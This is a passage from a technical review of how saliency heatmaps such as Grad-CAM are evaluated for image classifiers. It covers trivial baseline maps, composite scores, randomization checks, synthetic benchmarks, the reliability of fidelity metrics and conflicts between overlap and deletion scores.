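Domeniconi and colleagues found a trivial heatmap that all three parts of the ADCC fail to rule out. They tested three such maps: random noise, a map of ones with a single zero, and HalfCAM, which is 0.5 everywhere except for one pixel at 0 and one at 1. Because HalfCAM's values already run from 0 to 1, the usual rescaling leaves them unchanged. Masking an image with HalfCAM halves its brightness, and networks can often still recognise the darker photograph. If the average drop were 10%, the ADCC would be 3/(1 + 2 + 1.11), or 0.73. Grad-CAM scored between 0.54 and 0.78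 on Poppi and colleagues' six networks. On 1,000 ImageNet photographs and four networks, HalfCAM's average drop and ADCC were comparable to those of real methods.

Their own composite, ARCC, puts the ROAD score in place of the drop:

ARCC = 3 / (1/coherency + 1/(1 − complexity) + 1/ROAD)

HalfCAM orders pixels arbitrarily, so removing its hottest pixels should have about the same effect as removing its coolest, and ROAD should be close to zero. If ROAD were 0.02, HalfCAM's ARCC would be 0.06. In the experiment, ROAD and ARCC were low for all three trivial maps.

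ROAD passes this test by itself, so there must be another reason to use ARCC. Domeniconi and colleagues point out that ROAD uses only the ranking of the pixels. They raised every value in a Grad-CAM++ heatmap to the power 1/8, which makes most of the map hot (0.1 becomes 0.75). ROAD stayed at 0.71, while ARCC fell from 0.83 to 0.63. But the fall came entirely from coherency and complexity, neither of which measures whether the heat values match the network's behaviour. ARCC therefore also rewards compact and self-consistent heatmaps, and would give a lower score to a faithful map of a network that uses the whole scene.

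The printed formula also fails when ROAD is negative, which happens if the heatmap ranks pixels worse than chance. With a coherency of 1, a complexity of 0.5 and a ROAD of −0.25, ARCC would be −3. Software has to handle such cases separately, and how it does so could affect the average.

### Measuring the size of an increase

Zhang and colleagues kept average drop and average increase but added a third score, average gain, to expose heatmaps like Fake-CAM. Torres Figueroa (2024), in *Learning Discriminative Representations to Interpret Image Recognition Models*, gives the formula, where Yᵢ is again the class probability for the full image and Oᵢ the probability for the masked one:

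average gain = (100/N) Σᵢ max(0, Oᵢ − Yᵢ) / (1 − Yᵢ)

The denominator is the largest possible rise. A rise from 0.80 to 0.801 counts as a gain of 0.5%, and a rise from 0.80 to 0.90 counts as 50%. *Visual interpretability* (Sicre, 2023), a set of slides by another member of the Opti-CAM team, has Yᵢ as the denominator instead. A rise from 0.1 to 0.5 would then count as a gain of 400% rather than 44%. Torres Figueroa's version makes more sense because it cannot exceed 100%.

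Average gain separates Fake-CAM from real methods on convolutional networks. On ResNet-50, Fake-CAM had a gain of 1.6%, compared with 17.6% for Grad-CAM and 26.6% for Score-CAM. The separation is much weaker on the vision transformer ViT-B, where Fake-CAM and XGrad-CAM both had gains of 0.4% and LayerCAM had 0.2%. The real methods may deserve these low scores, since both had average drops above 80% on ViT-B and may work badly on that network.

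Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues accepted the criticism and stopped using average drop and average increase in their tests. *JAFAR* (2025), a paper on enlarging feature maps, reports all three scores but uses a different mask, which shows every pixel with positive heat at full brightness. Under this rule, HalfCAM would hide only one pixel, and even slight positive heat across the background would reveal it. Scores from the two kinds of mask are therefore not comparable.

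A weakness of average gain as a measure of fidelity is that it is positive only if hiding part of the image raises the network's confidence. In the three-region network used earlier, the class score is 0.95 with everything visible and lower for every other combination. Any heatmap that hides some regions therefore has a gain of zero, whether or not it shows the right ones. Average gain is also unstable when the network is nearly certain, since a rise from 0.999 to 0.9995 counts as a gain of 50%. It is useful as a check on average drop, as Zhang and colleagues propose, but ranking heatmaps by gain alone would favour those that hide distractions.

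### Randomizing the network

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo and colleagues (2018) tested attribution methods by replacing a trained network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer from last to first, and comparing the heatmaps from before and after. A network with random weights has lost what it learned, so a heatmap that stays the same cannot depend on that learning. In a second test, they compared heatmaps from networks trained on correct labels with heatmaps from networks trained on shuffled ones.

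Later papers disagree about whether Grad-CAM passed Adebayo and colleagues' randomization test. Taimeskhanov and colleagues report that it did, while Tjoa and Guan (2020), in *Quantifying Explainability of Saliency Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, report that its heatmaps stayed very similar after every layer was randomized. Adebayo and colleagues themselves concluded that Grad-CAM and plain gradients passed, and that guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM failed. Tjoa and Guan may have confused Grad-CAM with Guided Grad-CAM.

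Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues recently repeated the first test on more CAM methods, using 60 brain scans and five random draws. The table shows the rank correlation between each method's heatmaps before and after the researchers randomized only the final classifying layer. It also shows how often each method's hottest pixel fell on the tumour in 859 scans.

| Method | Correlation after randomizing the last layer | Pointing game |
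|---|---|---|
| Eigen-CAM | 1.00 | 12.2% |
| LayerCAM | 0.92 | 30.7% |
| Grad-CAM++ | 0.68 | 23.6% |
| XGrad-CAM | 0.49 | 7.2% |
| Grad-CAM | 0.33 | 19.9% |
| HiResCAM | 0.27 | 25.4% |

Eigen-CAM extracts the main pattern from the feature maps without using the class score, so changing the last layer cannot affect its heatmap. LayerCAM does use gradients, but it discards the negative ones at each position and adds up the rest over many feature maps. If the last layer is random, about half the gradients at each position are positive, and the sum mostly reflects where the feature maps are active. This probably explains the high correlation.

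LayerCAM also had the best pointing-game result of the eight existing methods in the study, although its heatmaps hardly depend on the classifier. It found tumours well perhaps because a tumour is an unusual patch that activates many features. Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues conclude that LayerCAM's pointing score is weak evidence of explanatory quality. Its fidelity scores did not clearly show this weak dependence on the classifier either. On 180 scans, LayerCAM's deletion area was 0.49 against Grad-CAM's 0.47, and its insertion area was 0.81 against 0.82.

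Passing the test is weaker evidence than failing it, because a heatmap of fresh random noise would have almost no correlation with its earlier version and would pass easily. Binder and colleagues (2023), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks for Evaluations of Deep Neural Network Explanations*, showed that uninformative heatmaps do well in this kind of test, and that randomizing the upper layers leaves the relative strength of the activations below largely intact. A feature map that was strongly active before is still likely to contribute strongly to the output, so even a faithful heatmap should change only in part. They concluded that the test is unsuitable for ranking heatmap methods.

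Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues' results support this. When they randomized more layers, Grad-CAM, HiResCAM and most of the other methods had correlations between 0.26 and 0.36, and the results varied more between random draws than between methods. They took the absolute value of each correlation, so even unrelated heatmaps would have an average correlation above zero. They use the test only to single out Eigen-CAM and LayerCAM, which is about all it can support.

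### Images with planted evidence

Researchers test whether a heatmap highlights the right region by creating images in which only one region can reveal the class. Randomizing a network tests only whether the heatmap depends on that network.

Domeniconi and colleagues pasted a circle, square or triangle, either filled or empty, onto crowded scenes from the *Where's Waldo?* picture books, which made six classes. The shape's colour, size, angle and position varied at random. All six classes shared the same backgrounds, so the background gave no clue to the class, and the test images used different scenes from the training images. The networks were about 99% accurate, so they were almost certainly using the shape.

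The aim was to find out which scores can be trusted. Domeniconi and colleagues ran ten attribution methods on four networks and measured how well each heatmap M matched the figure's mask G, using cosine similarity:

similarity = Σ M(i)·G(i) / (√Σ M(i)² · √Σ G(i)²)

They then correlated each fidelity score with this similarity. ARCC had the highest correlation and average drop the lowest.

A repeat of the comparison used FunnyBirds, a collection of computer-generated birds with removable parts. Its benchmark score is the average of three measures. Completeness measures how well a heatmap captures the parts the network needs, and correctness measures whether the heat on each part matches the change in the output when that part is removed. Contrastivity measures whether the heat moves to the appropriate parts when the tester requests a heatmap for another class. Average drop again had the lowest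 correlation, while ARCC and ROAD were about equal.

The poor result for average drop is convincing, because it recurs on two datasets with different definitions of the truth and is consistent with the results for trivial heatmaps. ARCC's lead over ROAD is less convincing. Domeniconi and colleagues included very small figures to challenge methods that produce coarse blobs. ARCC, unlike ROAD, rewards small heatmaps, so when the correct heatmap is small, its scores will tend to match the truth whether or not it measures what the network uses. The lead also disappeared on FunnyBirds, where the truth is based on the effects of removing parts.

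Like IoU, cosine similarity is higher for heatmaps that cover the whole object evenly. It is 0.85 for the 16-cell toy heatmap used to explain the overlap scores, and removing all the heat outside the object would raise it only to 0.95. The experiment ensures that the evidence lies in the figure, but the network may not use all of it. Domeniconi and colleagues also took their CAMs from the end of each network's shallowest stage, where the grid is fine but the maps are noisy, so the results may differ for CAMs taken from the last layer, as is usual.

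Tjoa and Guan tried to mark the decisive part separately. They drew artificial cells in nine classes, plus a tenth class with no cell. Some classes differ only in a detail. Three kinds of rectangular cell, for example, are identical apart from border colour. The reference heatmap assigns 0.9 to the distinguishing feature, 0.4 to the rest of the cell and 0 to the background. A pixel counts as correct only if the method's heat falls in the same band as the reference, which is much stricter than the pointing game.

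Tjoa and Guan fine-tuned three kinds of network, which reached accuracies of 95% to 99%, and tested eight attribution methods, including Guided Grad-CAM but no ordinary CAM. Recall was generally low because most methods highlighted edges and left the body of the cell blank, and Tjoa and Guan count those blank pixels as misses. But the body of a rectangular cell doesn't help to tell the three rectangular classes apart, so a network could ignore it, and a blank body might then be correct. The body's reference value of 0.4 reflects a person's view that an explanation should also show where the cell is. Tjoa and Guan say that the reference is subject to human judgement and that there may be no unique way to define it. For example, the reference heatmap for the class without a cell is empty, although the network must use something to decide that no cell is present.

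In CLEVR-XAI, the benchmark for which Arras and colleagues devised relevance mass accuracy, a network answers questions about computer-generated scenes of simple solids, such as what colour the small sphere is. The reference region is the object the question is about, so it can change even when the picture stays the same. A heatmap that always highlights the centre, or highlights every object equally, therefore scores poorly. But heat on other objects is not necessarily an error, because the network may have to process a large sphere to rule it out.

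### Regions that cannot affect the output

All of these benchmarks rely on an assumption about how the trained network uses the evidence. Researchers can avoid this assumption by building the network so that part of the image cannot affect the output. Any heat on that part is then an error, whatever the network has learned.

The grid pointing game only partly fixes the right answer in advance. It joins photographs of different classes into one large image and measures whether the heat for a class falls on the right tile, but a network might still use a neighbouring tile, for instance because it has a similar texture. Rao, Böhle and Schiele (2022), in *Towards Better Understanding Attribution Methods*, therefore disconnected the tiles so that only one of them could influence a given class score. They also argued for comparing attribution methods at the same layer, because methods are often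 applied at different depths, which alone can change their ranking.

Taimeskhanov and colleagues built a similar barrier into a network for ordinary photographs. They took a version of VGG-16 whose last feature maps have 14 rows and permanently set to zero the weights that connect the lowest nine rows to the next layer. The bottom 54 rows of pixels, or 24% of the image, therefore cannot affect the output. Pixels in the middle of the image still can, through the upper rows, because each cell in a feature map depends on a wide patch of the image. After training on ImageNet, the network correctly classified 66.5% of the validation photographs, compared with 71.5% without the barrier.

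The test images each contained two objects of the same class, with one in the hidden strip at the bottom. Taimeskhanov and colleagues made one set by stitching photographs together and another with an image generator. They measured the heat in the hidden strip as:

μ = √(sum of squared heat in the strip) / √(sum of squared heat in the whole image)

| Method | μ, stitched photographs | μ, generated images |
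|---|---|---|
| HiResCAM | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Score-CAM | 19.9% | 18.5% |
| Ablation-CAM | 21.0% | 20.8% |
| Grad-CAM | 22.7% | 21.6% |
| XGrad-CAM | 23.8% | 22.8% |
| Grad-CAM++ | 28.8% | 28.5% |
| Opti-CAM | 32.7% | 32.0% |
| Eigen-CAM | 51.7% | 55.8% |

These percentages are easy to misread because the formula takes square roots. A uniform heatmap would have a μ of √0.24, or 49%. Grad-CAM's 22.7% is less than half that, and means that about 5% of its squared heat is in the strip. The error is real, but Grad-CAM puts most of its heat in the part of the image that can affect the network's output. Eigen-CAM does slightly worse than a uniform heatmap.

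The table is also evidence against the scores that compare the full and masked images. Opti-CAM sets its weights separately for each image to keep the class score high when the network receives only the masked image. On an ordinary VGG-16, it had an average drop of 1.3% and an average gain of 71.2%, far better than Grad-CAM's 14.2% and 14.7%. Yet it put more heat in the hidden strip than Grad-CAM did. Adding heat to a region that cannot affect the network's output does not worsen either score. An overlap score could even improve because of this mistake if its reference region included both objects.

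Grad-CAM makes this error because it gives every row of a feature map the same average weight, including the nine disconnected rows. Taimeskhanov and colleagues prove that in a simple network with random weights, one fully connected layer and more than 20 feature maps, the expected Grad-CAM heat is positive wherever there is some activity in the image, including the disconnected part. HiResCAM does not average, so it shows nothing in the disconnected rows.

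HiResCAM can get a perfect result even if its heatmaps are incomplete. Its heat is confined to the top five of the 14 rows, or roughly the top third of the image, apart from slight blurring when the map is enlarged, but pixels well below that can still affect the class score. The test only detects heat on pixels that cannot influence the score, so a completely blank heatmap would have no errors. Deletion tests detect some of these omissions, because they penalise a heatmap that ranks important regions last.

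Grad-CAM passed the randomization test but failed here, which is a further reason for caution about the randomization test. That test requires a heatmap to change when the network's weights change, which is a much weaker requirement than showing which regions the network can use.

### From toy images to photographs

Fake-CAM and HalfCAM got misleadingly good average-drop scores on ordinary photographs with ordinary networks, so those results don't need to be generalized from an artificial test. The hidden-strip result depends on the network's architecture rather than on the pictures. Grad-CAM and HiResCAM produce identical maps at the last layer of a standard ResNet, so the error should be a concern for networks like VGG-16 and for maps taken from earlier layers, but not for the usual ResNet heatmap.

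Rankings of attribution methods carry over less well, and can change even between two sets of real images. On Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues' brain scans, where the average tumour fills 3.3% of the image, LayerCAM came first among the eight existing methods in the pointing game. On PASCAL photographs, where the average object fills 44%, it came sixth, scoring 84.8% against Grad-CAM's 89.0%. The two tests also used different networks, but object size probably matters, because a small target can fit inside a single cell of a coarse map. Relative to the image, Domeniconi and colleagues' small figures are closer in size to the tumours than to the objects in the photographs. They acknowledge that their images lack the variety of natural scenes, and plan to add more kinds of object, complex backgrounds and partly hidden objects.

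The largest difference is that photographs have informative backgrounds. Zhang and colleagues examined this by using the reference box as a heatmap for VGG-16. The average drop in class score was 67.2% when the network was given only the contents of the box and 44.0% when it was given only the background, so the background preserved more of the score than the object did. Grad-CAM heatmaps showed the same pattern, with a drop of 72.6% for the part inside the box and 52.1% for the part outside. Zhang and colleagues conclude that locating an object and explaining a classifier are not necessarily aligned.

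If this result holds, a heatmap confined to the object would misrepresent the network. The result is surprising enough to need confirmation with another method. Blackening either region creates a rectangle with hard edges, and the network's response to these rectangles may account for part of the two drops.

Moayeri, Pope and colleagues (2022), in *A Comprehensive Study of Image Classification Model Sensitivity to Foregrounds, Backgrounds, and Visual Attributes*, added noise to either the object or the background of ImageNet photographs and compared the resulting accuracies. They used noise instead of blacking out regions, and separated object from background with outlines instead of boxes. If noise on the object lowers accuracy more, the network is relatively more sensitive to the object. To their surprise, they found that ResNets trained to resist adversarial attacks (tiny changes designed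 to cause errors) were relatively more sensitive to the background than ordinary ResNets were.

Noise is not neutral either, but it preserves the object's position and much of its shape. The study also compared heatmaps with the same outlines, so overlap on real photographs can be checked against a measurement of the network that does not depend on any attribution method.

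## Whether the scores are reliable and agree with one another

A planted shape or a blocked region gives testers a known answer to check a score against. With ordinary photographs, which provide no such answer, testers can still check whether a score is consistent and whether it agrees with other scores of the same property. Failing these checks is stronger evidence against a score than passing them is for it, because scores can be consistent and agree with one another but all be wrong.

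### Consistency from image to image

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics*, Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues (2020) took three checks from psychometrics, the study of psychological tests. In their analogy, the network is the person who takes the tests, each attribution method is a test, and each image is an examiner who marks all the tests using the same fidelity measure.

| Check | What it compares | Meaning of a high value |
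|---|---|---|
| Inter-rater reliability | Rankings of the methods on different images | The same methods do well on every image |
| Inter-method reliability | Marks for different methods on the same images | The methods do well and badly on the same images |
| Internal consistency | Different fidelity scores for one method's heatmaps | The scores may measure the same property |

The first check uses Krippendorff's α:

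α = 1 − Dₒ/Dₑ

Dₒ is the disagreement between the images' rankings, and Dₑ is the disagreement expected by chance. If the methods rank in the same order on every image, α is 1, and if the rankings are random, it is about 0. For example, if three methods rank A, B, C on one image and B, A, C on another, their ranks differ by 1, 1 and 0, so the average squared difference, Dₒ, is 0.67. The average squared difference over all pairs of the six ranks, Dₑ, is 1.6, so α is 1 − 0.67/1.6 = 0.58. With thousands of images and no ties, α almost equals the average rank correlation between two images' rankings.

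Tomsett and colleagues trained a small convolutional network on CIFAR-10, a collection of 32-by-32-pixel pictures in ten classes, and used all 10,000 test images. They compared four attribution methods, none of them a CAM, and an edge detector, which does not use the network. They calculated AOPC twice, once removing the hottest pixels first and once the coolest. They also calculated a version of faithfulness correlation that removes one pixel at a time, often called the faithfulness estimate. The table shows α for AOPC after removing 100 pixels and for the faithfulness estimate on a sample of 100 pixels.

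| Score | Average colour, four methods | Random colours, four methods | Average colour, with edge detector | Random colours, with edge detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AOPC, hottest first | 0.37 | 0.13 | 0.48 | 0.22 |
| AOPC, coolest first | 0.23 | 0.28 | 0.24 | 0.28 |
| Faithfulness estimate | 0.04 | 0.09 | 0.18 | 0.10 |

Researchers often treat an α below 0.65 as unreliable, and the highest value here is 0.48. Even that value is partly due to the edge detector, which ranked low on most images and so made the rankings look more consistent.

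Tomsett and colleagues conclude that average scores are an unreliable guide to which method will be most faithful on a new image. This is right for single images, but the averages themselves can still be repeatable. The Spearman–Brown formula, a standard result in psychometrics, gives the reliability of an average over n examiners:

reliability of the average = nα / (1 + (n − 1)α)

Even with an α of 0.13, the average over 100 images has a reliability of 0.94. In the experiment, the confidence intervals around the averages were very narrow, although the scores varied widely between images. A benchmark can therefore rank methods stably but be of little help to a doctor looking at one scan.

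A stable ranking can also depend on the details of the test. When the hottest pixels were replaced first, gradient × input did best with the average colour as the replacement, and SHAP did best with random colours. When the coolest pixels were replaced first, the ranking was almost reversed, with gradient × input last and the edge detector among the top two. An edge detector's coolest pixels lie in flat patches of colour, and Tomsett and colleagues point out that replacing those patches with the average colour removes little information. Replacing pixels along an edge with the average colour changes the contrast but leaves the edge visible, so the hottest-first test doesn't fully remove the evidence either.

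The different scores agreed poorly on individual heatmaps. The correlation between the faithfulness estimate and AOPC with the hottest pixels removed first was between 0.00 and 0.34, depending on the attribution method. AOPC with the hottest pixels first and AOPC with the coolest first had correlations of 0.11 to 0.77. This is probably worse agreement, because a high AOPC is good when the hottest pixels go first and bad when the coolest go first, so images with a good result on one test tended to have a bad result on the other. A likely reason is that on some images the class score falls quickly whichever pixels the tester removes. AOPC then partly measures how fragile the prediction is, which has little to do with the heatmap.

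### Redundant scores and conflicting ones

Tomsett and colleagues' evidence is limited because it comes from one small network, and they describe their results as an illustration. In *An Experimental Investigation into the Evaluation of Explainability Methods for Computer Vision*, Stassin, Englebert and colleagues tested 14 scores on larger networks. They applied nine attribution methods, including CAMs such as Grad-CAM, Score-CAM and LayerCAM, to 2,000 ImageNet photographs with ResNet-50 and VGG-16, and to 2,000 CIFAR-10 pictures with another ResNet-50. They also included three uninformative heatmaps: random noise, an edge detector and a round blob in the centre.

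For each pair of scores, Stassin and colleagues used Kendall's τ to measure how similarly the two rank the methods on average. Without ties, τ is the share of method pairs that both scores put in the same order, minus the share they put in opposite orders. A τ of 0.9 means that the scores agree on 95% of pairs, and the researchers treat anything higher as a sign that one of the scores may be redundant.

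Two pairs of scores reached this level, and neither pair measures fidelity. Sparseness and complexity both measure how concentrated the heat is, and their τ was between 0.94 and 1.0 in the three experiments. Average sensitivity and maximum sensitivity both measure how much a heatmap changes when the image changes slightly, and their τ was between 0.88 and 1.0.

No two of the six fidelity scores had a statistically significant correlation in all three experiments. Faithfulness correlation and the faithfulness estimate came closest, with a τ of 0.82 for ResNet-50 and 0.73 for VGG-16 on ImageNet. But each τ is based on only 12 kinds of heatmap, and the researchers corrected for the number of comparisons, so a moderate agreement could easily have missed significance. The result is therefore stronger evidence that the fidelity scores are not redundant than that they conflict.

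The effect of the replacement value is harder to dismiss. Stassin and colleagues recalculated the fidelity scores with black, white and two kinds of random value. When they deleted small groups of pixels, some of the correlations between scores from different replacement values were below 0.2, which corresponds to agreement on about 60% of pairs, where chance would give 50%. Scores from deleting square patches were much more consistent, with all correlations above 0.85. The researchers recommend repeating fidelity tests with several replacement values.

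Gevaert, Rousseau and colleagues (2024) seem to find the opposite in *Evaluating feature attribution methods in the image domain*. They compared a constant colour, blur and random values as replacements on ImageNet, and versions of the same score correlated at 0.54 to 0.92, or at 0.75 or higher for deletion. They conclude that the versions are generally redundant and advise testers to choose one suitable replacement value instead of running them all.

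Both findings can be true, because the two studies compare different things. Gevaert and colleagues check whether a single attribution method does well on the same images under both versions, while Stassin and colleagues check whether the methods rank in the same order. Suppose method P has deletion areas of 0.10, 0.50 and 0.90 on three images with black pixels, and 0.12, 0.52 and 0.92 with blur, while method Q has 0.11, 0.51 and 0.91 both times. The images keep their order for each method, so Gevaert and colleagues' correlation would be 1. Yet P has the lower, and so better, area on every image with black pixels and the higher area on every image with blur. The same happened in Tomsett and colleagues' data, where the correlations between the two replacement values were 0.57 to 0.77 but the best method changed. Stassin and colleagues' advice is therefore safer for choosing between attribution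 methods.

### From one dataset to another

Gevaert and colleagues used eight datasets, from handwritten digits of 28 by 28 pixels to photographs of 224 by 224, with 256 correctly classified images from each. Most pairs of scores had low correlations, as in the two other studies. However, the hottest-first and coolest-first versions of a score agreed, whereas Tomsett and colleagues found that they disagreed. The two versions had strong negative correlations, but by Gevaert and colleagues' formulas, a low value is good in the first and a high value is good in the second. Whether the two versions agree evidently depends on the network, the images and the attribution methods.

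The α values were also low for most scores and varied between datasets, and no fidelity score was the most consistent on every dataset. The ranking of attribution methods also changed between datasets. DeepSHAP, a slower method related to DeepLIFT, did better than DeepLIFT on 60–80% of ImageNet images by most scores, but it did worse on most of the handwritten digits by almost all scores. CAMs did about as well as other methods on the digits but significantly worse on small pictures of clothes. Gevaert and colleagues recommend rerunning the tests for each new use instead of relying on published benchmarks.

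They also reduced one source of noise. Sensitivity-n, a relative of faithfulness correlation, samples only 100 random sets of pixels. Removing sets of larger segments instead made the results on large images much more repeatable. Patch deletion was also steady in Stassin and colleagues' study. Together, these results suggest that testers should remove regions rather than single pixels, especially when rating CAMs, whose grids can't distinguish neighbouring pixels. But the size of the regions may favour some methods. Gevaert and colleagues noticed that coarse and fine heatmaps tended to do well on different scores, and suggested that they may need different tests.

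### Scores applied to a transparent model

Miró-Nicolau, Jaume-i-Capó and Moyà-Alcover (2024), in *A comprehensive study on fidelity metrics for XAI*, replaced the neural network with a decision tree, a model that produces its output through a sequence of yes-or-no tests, each on one pixel. Anyone can see which pixels the tree used for a given image. The researchers marked those pixels as important, weighted them by how well each test sorted the training data, and treated the result as an explanation with perfect fidelity, so a good fidelity metric should give it the best possible score.

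They trained one tree on images of circles, squares and crosses on a black background, and another on similar images with textured backgrounds. Both trees predicted a number calculated from the count of each shape. The table gives the average scores on 2,000 images of each kind.

| Score | Value treated as perfect | Black background | Textured background |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness correlation | 1 | 0.79 | 0.30 |
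| Faithfulness estimate | 1 | 0.78 | 0.49 |
| AOPC, by regions | 1 | 0.22 | 0.23 |
| Infidelity | 0 | 5.99 | 86 million |

Miró-Nicolau and colleagues conclude that none of the four is reliable enough for real use. Their evidence supports a weaker conclusion, because a correct explanation need not reach these targets. If a tree predicts 0.5 for an image and no removal can take the prediction below 0, AOPC can't exceed 0.5 however good the explanation is. Infidelity requires heat values in the units of the output, but the weights from the training data are in other units. A pixel also matters only if the tree's earlier tests lead to one that uses it, so no fixed set of values can predict the effect of every removal.

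The difference between the two backgrounds is more informative. Replacing pixels with black does little to a background that is already black, but on a textured background it creates patterns that never occur in the training data. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues expected these unfamiliar images to worsen the scores, and three of the four got much worse. They write that all four did, but AOPC rose slightly. The two trees also learned different tests, so the background may not explain the whole change.

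Hedström and colleagues introduced MetaQuantus in 2023, a procedure for evaluating the scores themselves. According to Miró-Nicolau and colleagues' summary, it turns a set of conditions that a good score should meet into numerical measures. Pixel flipping, which is essentially deletion, did best among ten fidelity scores, but not perfectly. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues object that such a ranking depends on accepting the conditions, and that Hedström's conditions differ from Tomsett's. Their own test also depends on an assumption, that their explanation of the tree is perfect.

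### When the altered image is the problem

All removal tests rely on the assumption that the class score falls because the network has lost evidence. The score may also fall because the network was never trained on images with black rectangles. Suppose covering a hen with black lowers the "hen" score from 0.9 to 0.3, and covering an equally large piece of lawn lowers it to 0.4. Most of the fall comes from the rectangle, and a heatmap that highlighted the lawn would look nearly as faithful as one that highlighted the hen.

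This may explain why random noise ranked well under both pixel and patch deletion on ResNet-50 in Stassin and colleagues' study. Removing pixels in a random order scatters specks over the picture, which may disrupt the network's prediction sooner than removing one compact object would. None of the six fidelity scores consistently ranked all three uninformative heatmaps low.

ROAR, an early answer to this problem, retrains the network on the altered images. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen, 2026) reports that several attribution methods did hardly better than random rankings under ROAR. But this doesn't show that the heatmaps misrepresent the original network, because the retrained network can stay accurate by switching to other evidence. Gevaert and colleagues add that the outline of the removed area may itself reveal the class. They argue that ROAR measures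 which pixels are informative in the data, and left it out of their study because they wanted to know which pixels matter to a particular model. Tomsett and colleagues excluded ROAR because it can't rate an individual heatmap.

ROAD avoids retraining, but it fills gaps from neighbouring pixels, which can restore the information the tester meant to remove. Suppose a network recognises aeroplanes partly by blue sky. If the tester removes a patch of sky, ROAD will fill it with the same blue, so the class score will stay high and the sky will wrongly appear not to matter.

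Impact coverage, one of the scores in Gevaert and colleagues' study, adds evidence instead of removing it. The tester places an adversarial patch on the image, a small pattern designed to change the network's answer. The tester then calculates the IoU between the patch's pixels and an equal number of the heatmap's hottest pixels. Since the patch caused the new answer, a faithful heatmap should highlight it. Impact coverage had the highest α values among the scores that test whether a heatmap is correct. But the network may have needed only part of the patch, and a heatmap that highlights only that part gets a lower IoU. This may be why coarse heatmaps scored better than fine ones. Adversarial patches also tend to have strong contrasts, so a method that merely highlights contrast would score well.

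Testers could also train a network from the start on images with missing regions, then explain and test that same network. Images with deletions would resemble its training data, and unlike ROAR, the test would examine the model that produced the heatmaps. However, training on such images may make a network spread its reliance over more of the image, so the results might not apply to the network in use.

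### Breast scans with four replacement values

In a detailed recent example, Poolpol and colleagues use a model that classifies MRI scans of a single breast as no lesion, benign or malignant. The model is a vision transformer, which divides an image into patches and passes information between them through a mechanism called attention. A tester can therefore delete a patch by blocking all attention to it, without having to fill in a replacement value. Ordinary convolutional networks have no equivalent way to delete part of an image.

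The researchers compared this attention masking with three replacement values on 116 test scans. Their "black" and "white" were ten standard deviations below and above the average brightness, outside the range of the real scans. The table shows deletion areas, where lower is better.

| Order of removal | Black | White | Darkest value in the scan | Attention masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.355 | 0.409 | 0.476 | 0.512 |
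| HiResCAM | 0.358 | 0.383 | 0.388 | 0.417 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.347 | 0.332 | 0.323 | 0.336 |
| Gradient Attention Rollout | 0.346 | 0.342 | 0.327 | 0.336 |

With black patches, Grad-CAM is hardly better than a random order, and the two 95% confidence intervals overlap (0.338–0.356 and 0.348–0.363). With attention masking, the intervals are far apart (0.314–0.358 and 0.479–0.546). HiResCAM is slightly worse than random with black patches but clearly better with attention masking. A tester who used only black patches would conclude that these heatmaps contain almost no information about the model.

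The values in the black column are probably so similar because black patches ruin the prediction almost at once. Poolpol and colleagues weight the three classes equally, so a model that returned the same probabilities for every scan would average about one third, and all the values in that column are close to this. Removing random patches with attention masking harms the prediction much less, as one would expect if most patches of a scan are irrelevant to the diagnosis.

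Poolpol and colleagues also emphasise that the ranking of methods depends on the replacement value, but the evidence for this is weaker. Grad-CAM and Gradient Attention Rollout, a method designed for transformers, lead in every column. They swap first place between columns, but the gaps between them are much smaller than the confidence intervals. Their lead over a random order changes most.

Some attribution methods produce one heatmap for the whole prediction, while Grad-CAM produces one for each class. To compare them fairly, Poolpol and colleagues made a version of Grad-CAM that averages over the classes and ignores the signs of the gradients. With attention masking, this version had a deletion area of 0.475, much closer to the random order's 0.512 than to ordinary Grad-CAM's 0.336. Part of a method's advantage in such tests may therefore come from producing a heatmap for a specific class.

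The model was right on only 57% of the test scans, and the results come from one architecture and one task. Fidelity doesn't require an accurate model, but heatmaps may be easier or harder to rank on a more accurate one. Attention masking assumes that the transformer handles missing patches well, and the wider gaps between methods don't prove that it does.

### A clash between IoU and deletion

If fidelity scores often disagree with one another, we can expect them to disagree with overlap scores too. *Adjoint Inversion Reveals Holographic Superposition and Destructive Interference in CNN Classifiers* (Shu, 2026) gives an example. Shu's method reconstructs the image from each feature map in the last layer, combines the reconstructions using the weights for the class, and takes the strength of each pixel in the result as its heat. The resulting heatmap is much more detailed than a CAM. Shu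 ran the comparison on ConvNeXt-Base, a modern convolutional network, using the CUB collection of bird photographs.

| Method | IoU | Pointing game | Deletion (lower is better) | Insertion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.401 | 0.614 | 0.489 | 0.563 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 0.345 | 0.705 | 0.409 | 0.628 |
| Score-CAM | **0.576** | 0.544 | 0.426 | 0.573 |
| Shu's method | 0.319 | **0.888** | **0.164** | **0.762** |

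Score-CAM has by far the best IoU and Shu's method has the worst, but Score-CAM's deletion area is 2.6 times that of Shu's method. Score-CAM would therefore rank first in a paper that reported only IoU and third in one that reported only deletion. Shu argues that the network relies on small distinctive parts of a bird, so a faithful heatmap should not fill the bird's outline.

The pointing game is also an overlap score, but its results agree with those of deletion. Score-CAM has the lowest pointing accuracy of the four methods and Shu's has the highest. So the conflict on these photographs is mainly between a score that measures how well a heatmap covers the whole object and scores that measure how well it finds the most important part.

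The scores give no reason to single out Score-CAM, as Shu does in suggesting that its smooth maps lose their connection to how the network decides. Its deletion area on the birds is better than Grad-CAM's. On photographs of cats and dogs, it has the best IoU of the three CAMs (0.470, against 0.294 and 0.245) and the best deletion area (0.571, against 0.641 and 0.654). The large gap is between Shu's fine-grained map and all three coarse ones. Some of it may reflect better fidelity, but deletion also tends to favour fine maps. Stassin and colleagues observed that sparse, detailed heatmaps usually outperform others on fidelity scores, and they advise comparing only methods with similar maps.

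Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues found the same disagreement among overlap scores. On PASCAL photographs, their SVD-Fusion CAM had the best pointing accuracy, at 94.7%, but an IoU of only 26.1%, compared with 42.8% for Grad-CAM++. They attribute the low IoU to the large objects in the collection, which a diffuse map covers more fully than a concentrated one. For objects that filled less than a tenth of the image, their method also had the highest IoU.

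### What recent CAM papers report

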